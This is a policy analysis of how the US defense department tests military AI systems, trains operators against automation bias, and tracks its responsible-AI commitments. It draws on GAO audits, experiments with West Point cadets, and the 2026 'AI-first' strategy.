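The manual still applies to everyone it covered before the cuts. The services' test agencies run the tests, and their duties are the same whether the central office has 30 civilians or 126. If several layers of officials really were checking the same plans, a smaller office could speed up testing without making it worse.

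Evaluations of operators depend unusually heavily on central review, though, because the Department of Defense manual leaves so much about them open. A reviewer can easily see whether a test plan includes recall, but judging its evaluation of "confidence" requires knowing the difference between a trust survey and a test of reliance. The manual's list of experts for AI test teams includes specialists in AI, learning models and data, but not in human factors, although the department has separate instructions on human-systems integration. A central reviewer who knows the subject may therefore be the only person to notice that a plan would produce a meaningless score.

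The office also reviews requests to depart from the manual, but only for systems on its oversight list, which shrank by about a third in a year. If testers leave operators out of the tests of an unlisted system, people outside the component might never ask why.

### What would count as rigorous testing of Agent Network

According to Richard and colleagues, when the department launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout the development and fielding of the system, whose AI agents present commanders with options. The promise includes no measure, so an outsider cannot tell what result would break it.

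The existing rules do not fill the gap. Most current AI agents run on language models. If Agent Network's agents do too, the 2024 manual does not cover them, because it excludes generative AI, and the first release of the developmental guidebook postponed the subject. The department can still apply the manual's procedures voluntarily, and it may have stricter classified test plans. In either case, the rigor of the testing depends on choices that outsiders cannot check against a published rule.

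To keep the promise in a way that helps show whether confidence is justified, the department would need to start with a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. For example, it could claim that brigade staff officers given five minutes to consider a proposal to move air defenses will reject at least 90% of proposals based on outdated reports and accept at least 90% of sound ones.

Testers could check this in an exercise by putting outdated reports into some of the sources, letting the agents produce proposals, and recording what officers decide. Rejecting 29 out of 29 faulty proposals would support the first half of the claim at 95% confidence, and accepting 29 out of 29 sound proposals would support the second. The cases would have to be independent, and the exercise would need several officers, because one careful officer's decisions are little evidence of how others would decide.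 Someone would then have to explain why officers and agents should behave in service as they did in the exercise, even though the agents can choose different sources and build up memory over time.

Workload needs its own test. Suppose the network produces 60 options an hour and an officer needs three minutes to check one properly, so the officer can check 20. If 5% of the options are faulty, three faulty ones arrive each hour, and an officer who checks options at random will examine only one of them on average. If the officer approves the other 40 unread, the log will show human approval for every option. Richard and colleagues describe a similar danger under the heading "When approval becomes a rubber stamp", and warn against assuming there is human oversight just because an operator is present.

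They also sort test methods for such systems into those that testers can use now, those that exist but haven't been validated for agentic systems, and gaps where nobody has identified a method. The department could make its promise much more informative by publishing which commitments fall into each group. The air-defense example mostly needs methods that testers can use now, because they already know the proposal's fault and the officers' choice is recorded. It would be much harder to support a claim that officers will notice when the network's priorities have gradually changed over several months.

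"Oversight" would have the clearest meaning if DOT&E put Agent Network on its list and reviewed the tests independently. But because the office has withdrawn its public reports, people outside government might still not learn whether the officers in the test caught the faulty proposals.

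## What training is required and whether it improves reliance

Few operators read test reports, so they depend on training to learn what the testers found. The Pathway's goal for operators rests on the theory that a "standard level of technological familiarity and proficiency" will give them justified confidence. The Pathway does not define that level, and later evidence casts doubt on the theory. Some evidence supports giving operators practice with feedback and telling them how well a particular system has been tested. Much less evidence supports teaching general facts about AI, and familiarity alone can lead people to rely on a system too much.

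### The training tasks

Under line of effort 2.2.1, vendors are to supply training and manuals for each AI system's operators before the department fields the system. Lines of effort 6.2.1 to 6.2.3, under the AI Workforce tenet, concern general education, covering curricula, standards, and the integration of this material into the components' own courses.

The Pathway separates training on a specific system from education about AI only by putting them under different tenets. It does not specify how much of each an operator needs. An image analyst could take a course on the department's ethical principles, read the vendor's manual, and never see the software make a mistake.

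None of the four tasks sets a standard that an operator must meet, such as catching a minimum share of wrong labels. The 6.2 tasks require officials to write standards but let them decide the content. Meeting a standard for courses, such as a required number of hours, would not show whether anyone had learned when to overrule the software.

Vendors know their products best, so it makes sense for them to explain the controls and error messages. They are less suited to explaining a product's weaknesses, because a frank manual may reduce sales. A manual can also go out of date. If a vendor writes one using its own accuracy figure of 95%, and a field test later finds 88%, analysts who learned from the manual will expect five errors in every 100 labels and get 12, unless somebody revises the course.

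The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department published in 2023, gives training a more precise aim. It says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations as well as its capabilities and to reduce the risk of automation bias (over-reliance), but it doesn't set a pass mark either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

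In December 2023 GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, which the 6.2 tasks are meant to train. The department had defined AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists, but it had not entered the roles in its personnel systems or developed a qualification program. It later planned to code the roles by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by March 2027. GAO still listed its recommendations as open in September 2025. Until officials know who belongs to the AI workforce, they can't calculate what share of it has had training. An image analyst who uses AI all day but doesn't build it may not count as part of that workforce.

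### Training for GenAI.mil

Most of the department's AI users now work with general-purpose language models. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which at first offered only a version of Google's Gemini. Joint Base San Antonio reported that Hegseth told all personnel to learn the tool and start using it in their work immediately. By June 2026 more than 1.6 million personnel had used it, according to CDAO (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 1.7 million of a workforce of about three million had used it by the end of August, when the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

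The department offered free training to all employees in its launch announcement. However, users told DefenseScoop that December that they had received no training or guidance, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Both accounts may be accurate, because employees can easily miss an optional online course. DefenseScoop also reported concerns about an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before Hegseth's order. In a February 2026 release, the department said comprehensive training for all personnel would continue.

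According to the launch announcement, the training sessions were "designed to build confidence in using AI". That aim suits employees who are too wary to try a useful tool. But by that standard, the training would count as a success if everyone left more confident, including people who already believed everything the model wrote.

Others describe the purpose of training similarly. According to MeriTalk, the Marine Corps' AI lead said that wider adoption of GenAI.mil would depend less on technology than on training, leadership and showing personnel how the tools could help them. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to get "comfortable with agents". Stassis (2026) reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said simulations and exercises would be key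 to boosting operators' trust in the uncrewed aircraft that are to fly with piloted ones. Simulators could also show pilots when an uncrewed aircraft fails, but an instructor told to boost trust has little reason to use them that way.

The February release also cited GenAI.mil's "proven reliability, evidenced by its 100% uptime since launch". Uptime is the share of time a service is available. A language model that answered every question wrongly could still have 100% uptime, so the figure gives an officer no reason to believe a particular answer.

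GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it provides. The advice is sound, but it applies equally to every sentence, so it does not help users decide where to look. Suppose a model summarises 30 patrol reports in 40 statements, two of them false. An officer who checks all 40 may save little time, but checking only ten at random leaves a 56% chance of missing both errors. A short lesson on the mistakes the model tends to make in these summaries could help the officer choose which ten to check.

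The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on about 1 question in 1,000. If they make the same mistakes, that could rise to as many as 100. Users would need training to know which case is closer to the truth for their work. They might also choose the answer they like best.

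The Defense Standardization Program's August 2026 briefing for technical personnel, *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), was meant to cover the platform's capabilities, its security guardrails and how to use it to extract information from technical specifications. In the same month, a RAND report proposed "stackable" certificates that would build AI skills over time, according to Stassis's *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). Certificates could supply the standard that the Pathway lacks, but only if people had to catch a model's errors to earn them. A certificate for passing an exam on only vocabulary and prompt-writing would be weak evidence of justified confidence.

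### Does knowing more about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people with more background in AI relied on it differently. In 2022, before most people had used a language model, they surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was correct, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

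The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity with AI, experience of using it or of programming, and two quiz questions that only 25 people answered correctly. According to their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

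The rise is better supported than the fall. For a background score of b, the model multiplies the odds of changing an answer by:

e^(1.289b − 1.547b²)

In the model, the chance rises from 20% for people with no background to a peak of 25% when the background score, b, is about 0.42. It falls to 16% when b is 1, but no participant scored above 0.9, where the chance is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the simple averages peaked at a score of around 0.22. An official planning a basic AI course could not tell from these results whether it would take people up to the peak or past it.

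The experiment did not directly measure over-reliance, because these rates count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn do report that among people with the least confidence in their own ability at the task, accuracy after AI advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

People also chose how much to learn about AI, so those with more background may have differed in other ways, such as being more patient or better at spotting patterns. To find out whether a course changes behavior, researchers would have to assign people to it at random.

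Skill at the task seemed to help people judge the AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer about 20% of the time when the AI was "extensively tested" and 16% when it was still in testing. Those who did badly in practice changed their answers at about the same rate in both cases. An analyst who is good at identifying vehicles without software may therefore be better able to use a test report on the software.

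### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets, about 45% of those invited, were all taking a compulsory course in international relations. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

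| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow right advice, by the researchers' count | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

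The last two rows include both AI and human advisers. The cadets reported about as much trust in AI as the civilians but followed its wrong advice less than half as often, a difference that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

The experiment's result for testing comes closest to justified confidence. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between them. But the cadets saw only a one-sentence description, not test results. The advice was also no more likely to be right when the adviser was "well tested", so relying on the description could not improve their scores.

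Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from the similar figures for right advice that both groups were about equally reluctant to follow it. But those figures probably greatly overstate under-reliance. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet already agreed with the AI. The advice would have been right in about 258 of these. Cadets could have rejected it 229 times only if their first answers were wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, but they got 77% right in practice. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet probably already had the right answer and kept it.

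The same problem affects the other comparison, but there it understates the cadets' advantage. People could follow wrong advice only if their first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, cadets kept about 90% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and civilians kept about 65%. These estimates are rough because the rounds, unlike the practice, had time limits. The published counts also do not show how many wrong first answers the AI could have corrected, so it is unclear whether cadets judged the advice better or were just less willing to change their minds.

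The difference is also hard to attribute to training. The academy teaches all cadets about AI and military decision-making, but it also selects them, and they may have tried harder at a military task. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier. They scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so many may not have understood the task or paid much attention. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes toward AI, and background in AI.

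In that analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' better results, people who knew more about AI should probably have done better within each group too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they cannot prove that training made the difference. They suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, officers from other services and more senior officers.

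The experiment also provides little evidence about language models. Its AI gave one of two labels, which the cadets could compare with a picture. A staff officer who reads a model's summary has far more to check, and the false statements may sound as plausible as the true ones. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians who worked with a language model were trained for their task, yet they kept only 65% of their right answers when the model was wrong.

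Military reports on AI in use often measure speed and output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. The gain in efficiency is large, but it does not show how often the 20 people caught the software's errors or whether they would notice if its performance declined.

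### Experience without the right training

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people can misjudge automation when they learn about it only by using it. Drivers often get driver-assistance features by buying a newer car or receiving a software update, with no exam or certification. In studies they cite, drivers began to misuse or misunderstand the features after only a few encounters. In another, people who started with a more capable system tended to extend the same trust to systems that might be less capable. An officer who has had good results writing memos with a language model might similarly expect too much of a planning agent.

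Even people who know a product well can become complacent. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal US crash involving the system, in 2016. He wrote that he "got so comfortable" with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls, though he presumably knew he was supposed to watch the road.

Warnings may not be enough to fix this. The driver in the fatal crash had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and added more alerts through a software update, which came with optional notes but no training. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users' understanding, which the Pathway's training tasks lack.

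They also compare two air-defense systems to show how organisations influence reliance. They describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased toward the system, and the Navy's use of Aegis, a shipboard combat system, as biased toward the human. They attribute such differences to each service's procedures, doctrine, training and certification. On this account, a service can teach operators to accept or question a machine's judgment, and may do so without anyone deciding to.

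Razin and Alexander report that the Patriot crews who made mistakes in 2003 had learned to trust the system when it showed something unusual. Their mistakes did not come from a simple lack of training, and more hours of the same training might have made the problem worse. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years of Patriot experience, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The operator is present and can stop a launch, but lacks the knowledge to tell when to.

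Favoring human judgment over a machine's output is also risky. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If so, training operators only to doubt the machine would have made such a mistake more likely.

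The comparison shows that training can increase or decrease reliance, but it cannot isolate the effect of training because the two systems have different missions and the services differ in doctrine and certification. Accident reports also omit the many occasions when crews accepted a wrong identification or rejected a right one without harm, so nobody can calculate reliance rates from them.

### Information about the situation

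In Karen Feigh's study, people who better understood an AI system's information trusted it less but were better at spotting its mistakes, which suggests another way to help operators. Usually, an AI system collects data and makes a suggestion, and a person approves or rejects it. Feigh argued that the person's job is often difficult and sometimes impossible, because they see only the last step of the process.

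The study examined people's initial judgments, their final decisions, and how far they and the AI shared an understanding of the situation. These measures address reliance more directly than speed or output would. The National Academies summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much a military display could benefit.

If people trusted the AI too much at first, a fall in trust is part of the improvement. An instructor who surveyed trust before and after giving people such information might see that fall and conclude that the information had failed to help. The "confidence" that GenAI.mil's training is supposed to build has the same weakness as a measure of success.

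Feigh's study examined information provided for a decision, not a training course, but training could use the same idea. Instructors could teach analysts to check when, where and with which camera an image was taken before looking at the software's label. An analyst who knows the image shows snow can then remember that the software does badly on snow. An officer using a language model would need to know which reports the model had processed and how old they were.

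### Which training has evidence behind it

The strongest evidence for practice with feedback comes from Li and Steyvers's experiment, in which participants learned to interpret an overconfident AI's scores when they were told immediately whether each answer was right. In the five practice rounds of the aircraft experiments, participants got feedback on their own answers but did not see the AI's. That kind of practice can teach people how good they are at a task, but not when the AI is likely to fail.

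Some evidence also supports exposing people to a machine's failures. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests, including in health care, of people working with AI that performs well, moderately or poorly. Experts in these tests often struggled to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them. These results show why people need practice with AI failures, but they do not establish that such practice solves the problem.

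| Kind of training | Evidence on reliance | Place in the Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about AI | Weak and mixed. Some background went with more changes of answer, and background did not predict who followed wrong advice | Curricula under 6.2.1 to 6.2.3 |
| How well a particular system has been tested | Promising. Cadets took it into account, but nobody varied their training | Possible under 2.2.1, if vendors include it |
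| Practice with feedback on the machine's answers | Good in one simple laboratory task | Left to whoever designs the course |
| Exposure to the machine's failures | Fairly good evidence that varying accuracy reduces over-reliance, but less on planned training | Left to whoever designs the course |
| Use of the system without instruction | Can increase over-reliance | Counts toward the "familiarity" in the goal |

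The Pathway is therefore most explicit about general education, the kind of training with the weakest evidence. General education can still be useful, because an analyst who has never heard that software can fail on unfamiliar images may not understand a warning about snow, and people who buy or approve AI need to understand the technology for other reasons. But the department should not expect a general course to improve reliance on a particular system unless tests have shown that it does.

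Task 2.2.1 leaves room for better methods, and it is reasonable to let instructors choose them rather than strategists, since practice for a pilot will look very different from practice for a logistics clerk. However, a vendor who supplies a manual and a two-hour demonstration has also carried out the task as written. To prevent this, the contract would have to specify practice with feedback and a test at the end.

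Practice on ordinary cases may not be enough when errors are rare. If labeling software is right 99% of the time, a trainee who works through 50 typical images has a 61% chance of never seeing it fail. An instructor could plant ten errors among the 50, but the trainee might then expect the software to be wrong 20% of the time and reject too many correct labels. To counter this, the instructor could explain that the errors were planted, give the true error rate, and finish with a longer session at that rate. This method would need to be tested on analysts to find out whether it works.

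The department could run such a test fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign analysts to the usual course or to one with planted errors and immediate feedback, then compare how they perform on the same images. Suppose that when the software is wrong, analysts keep their right answers 65% of the time after the usual course and 75% of the time after the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, testers would need about 325 decisions from each group in which the analyst was initially right and the software was wrong. If each analyst made ten such decisions, each group would need about 33 analysts, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

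Testers would also have to measure how often analysts accepted the software's corrections, in case the course had just taught them to ignore the software. They should repeat the test months later to see whether the improvement lasts.

Training on a particular system also goes out of date. An update to Gemini may change where it makes mistakes, and someone who has spent nine months learning its mistakes cannot assume that ChatGPT or Grok makes the same ones. The department would have to decide how large a change must be to require new training, and who must provide that training before people start using the new version.

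## Whether the strategy's commitments were tracked and carried out

According to EconoTimes, the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway appeared. Officials can produce this count because the Pathway numbered its tasks and named an office for each. The count does not show whether operators' confidence has become better justified, and the measures in the department's newer AI strategy are mostly about speed and use.

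### What the Pathway set out to count

Lines of effort 1.1.3 and 1.1.4, under the governance tenet, concern metrics of adoption and progress on the lines of effort themselves. Both counts are useful because testers cannot use a toolkit until it is built, and an auditor can ask a named office why its task is late.

But these are counts of activity. Suppose a component appoints a responsible AI lead, publishes a test framework and puts labeling software in every intelligence unit. When the software is wrong, analysts who had the right answer stick with it only one time in four. The component then improves its training, and they stick with it three times in four. The counts would be the same before and after the training.

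Counting completed tasks also gives every task the same weight. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was designating or hiring responsible AI leads in the components. Designating a lead takes much less time than developing a framework for testing how people and systems work together. If offices tend to finish the easier tasks first, the 55% of tasks that are done may represent much less than 55% of the work.

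The total also doesn't show how much of the Warfighter Trust tenet remains unfinished. The CDAO's 2024 framework for human-systems integration may well complete line of effort 2.1.5, but offices could finish most of the tenet's tasks without measuring any operator's reliance on AI.

A more informative count would be the number of AI systems in service for which testers have measured how often operators accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. This count would not show whether the results were good, but officials could raise it only by observing operators.

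### What the 2026 audit found

GAO published its review of responsible AI in the department on October 14, 2026. The audit took two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary. GAO surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

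| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none for the selected system |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had established them or taken steps to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps to establish them |

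GAO cautions that the results do not generalise to the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn the ten cases at random, they would be too few for a precise estimate, because four out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%.

The answers on requirements are probably the most important for operators. If the requirements leave out the tenets, including Warfighter Trust, a test team has little reason to examine operators' confidence beyond what the testing manual calls for. The four answers do not show that those systems perform badly, since a system can have a strict accuracy requirement that nobody has connected to the tenets.

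The four teams that had found no risks may be a greater worry than the six that had found some, because almost any system has some risk in combat. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives prominence to the officials from the six. The other four teams may not have looked for risks, or their projects may have been too new. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

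In their comments, the Marine Corps and the Air Force described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the department does much of its most dangerous work. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This makes it harder to follow the testing manual, which requires test data to share no examples with the developers' data. Testers who cannot see a vendor's training data cannot check for overlap, but they could avoid it by testing on images taken after the vendor finished training.

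GAO ran the survey between June 12 and August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes. The answers therefore predate the January 2026 strategy and can't show whether its emphasis on speed has changed how components treat the tenets.

### The lapsed council and the empty posts

The Responsible AI Working Council also did not meet for most of the survey period. The council drafted the Pathway and has been the department's permanent working-level forum on responsible AI since May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

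Officials from four components told GAO that during that period they had faced problems that collaboration would have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, and that Air Force officials struggled to learn from other components while building their own governance structure. The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, so GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.

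The CDAO was also short of responsible AI staff. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. That left three people for 378 reported uses of AI, and CDAO officials thought the true number of uses was probably higher. The components carry out most of the work, so the division does not have to examine each use itself. But officials in the survey told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply the tenets.

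These problems began before the current push for speed. The department's coordinating council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the previous administration, when the department officially favored caution. That November, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the CDAO was overdue on an implementation plan and on AI policy, and that roles were unclear.

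GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both in an email. NPR confirmed with GAO that the department had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

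A charter and seven more staff would make it easier to finish the remaining tasks, but the department could carry out both recommendations without finding out whether operators rely on AI appropriately.

### The CDAO's move

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after its move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The move reversed a 2021 decision to place the office directly under the deputy secretary. Hicks said that decision was meant to produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

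Some analysts warned that the 2025 move could sideline or bury the department's AI efforts. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the department's innovation offices together under its chief technology officer had let the CDAO work much faster.

Later evidence partly supports Mapes. More than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil within about six months of its launch, so AI adoption does not appear to have been sidelined. The analysts' fear applies better to the responsible AI staff, since seven of their ten posts were empty and the reorganisation was a reason not to fill them. However, the council started meeting again in the same month as the move.

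The new structure also gives one official two tasks that can conflict. The under secretary supervises the CDAO, which leads on responsible AI, and now also runs a board that removes obstacles to fielding AI. If a CDAO tester wants another month to study how operators use a system, and its program manager calls that month an obstacle, both sides answer to the under secretary, who can settle the dispute quickly but has less reason to favor delay.

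### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) as a six-page memorandum on January 9, 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network.

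Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and considers moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what people intend. He also tells the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to the department within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

The thirty-day deadline favors tests of the model alone. Running a new model on a stored set of test questions may take only hours, but thirty days is short for learning how people use it. In the earlier example of 100 checked images a week, reviewers needed about ten weeks to estimate how often a unit accepts wrong labels. If a vendor released a new version every two months, the unit would have to change models before reviewers had finished measuring how it used the old one.

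Hegseth's wording on testing is ambiguous. He orders the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. This could mean that officials should remove whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech with the same ambiguity, in which Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

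The monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement, including a test, unless a statute imposes it. Much of the testing manual's detail, such as its items on users' confidence, probably rests on the department's own authority, so the board could presumably waive it. The board's power to do so doesn't show that it has waived any tests, and a program can also ask for a waiver from a rule that really is pointless.

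The memorandum's unclassified text does not contain the word "trust" or "confidence". A section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" calls for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism". It bars the department from using models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models free from vendors' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gives the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and acquisition officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

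Truthful answers would make a model more trustworthy, so the demand for objectivity overlaps with the older meaning of responsible AI. The contract terms concern permission, and allowing every lawful use does not show that a model is dependable in any of them. The department's reliability principle still requires explicit, well-defined uses. Officials can follow both rules if they remember that a permitted use may not have been tested.

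### What the new strategy counts

Hegseth also orders new metrics, and says that decisions about future funding will "principally" depend on system usage and mission impact.

| Measure | Document | What it can show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on lines of effort | Pathway | Whether offices finished their tasks | Whether the products changed how operators work |
| Adoption | Both | How widely people use AI | Whether they should rely on it in those cases |
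| Deployment velocity and cycle time | January strategy | How fast systems reach users and how fast units work | Errors that people make by hurrying |
| System usage | January strategy | How much operators use a tool | Over-reliance |
| Mission impact | January strategy | Whether results improve, if officials define the results well | Why they improve, and whether they would last if conditions changed |

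Mission impact is the most promising of these, but its usefulness depends on how it is defined. Suppose one analyst checks each label and files 200 images in a shift, with 194 labeled correctly. Another accepts every label and files 1,000 images, with 900 labeled correctly. For a rough traffic count, the second approach may be better because it produces far more correct labels. It is worse if a wrong label does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a correct label does good, as it might when the labels guide artillery. On a metric that counts images per shift, the second analyst would score five times as high in both cases.

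Linking funding to usage makes this more serious, because a team that tells operators when to ignore its tool may lower its usage figure and lose funding to a team that does not.

Some parts of the strategy could still produce good evidence about operators. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days. One of the pace-setting projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technologists to test new ways of fighting. Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation. Either project could test whether operators catch an AI system's mistakes if organisers planted errors and scored the operators' decisions.

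### Whether the Pathway is still in force

The January strategy neither mentions nor rescinds the Pathway. But Hegseth orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, which gives officials a reason to revise the Pathway. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch plans to develop new policy or adjust existing policy.

Other evidence suggests that the department has kept the Pathway in place. The CDAO was still recording progress on the Pathway's 64 lines of effort in April 2026, three months after the memorandum. GAO treated the Pathway's division of responsibilities as current in October, and the department accepted recommendations meant to help carry out responsible AI.

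Earlier changes of strategy also left the Pathway in place. According to an earlier GAO review, the department's 2023 strategy on data, analytics and AI replaced its 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 data strategy, but GAO does not list the Pathway among the documents replaced. The 2023 strategy remains in use. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from April 2026, cites it as an authority alongside the January memorandum and the National Defense Strategy, but does not cite the Pathway as one. That omission may be a better guide to the Pathway's present influence than its formal status.

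The Pathway was never binding. Czyz told NPR that the 2021 document behind the tenets is "a memo" and "not a department instruction", although people who build AI in the department understood the tenets to be important. A program manager who has to choose between a voluntary tenet and a deadline on which the deputy secretary gets monthly reports will usually put the deadline first, even though nobody has repealed the tenet.

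### Are safeguards disappearing faster than their replacements arrive?

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. In May 2026 it increased the number of companies authorised to supply frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but in their view it did not expand evaluation, staff or legal capacity to match.

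Kane and Chaudhry make a similar criticism of a presidential memorandum of June 5. The memorandum names assurance as one of four pillars and defines it as making sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", among other things. They say it doesn't assign this work to any office or direct funding to it, and that it also calls for new models within a month.

They add that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their status. The second claim is a little too sweeping, since the department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June and published user numbers for GenAI.mil. But the demonstrations were meant to show how well the systems work for the people who use them, and neither a launch nor a user count shows that.

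Kane and Chaudhry predict that operators will make two opposite errors. They may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, and they will learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails. Both can happen in turn if operators accept everything at first and then give up on the model after an unexpected failure. The paper's figures on false answers come from HalluLens, a benchmark that predates the models the department was fielding by August 2026, but the argument holds as long as a model's reliability varies a lot between tasks.

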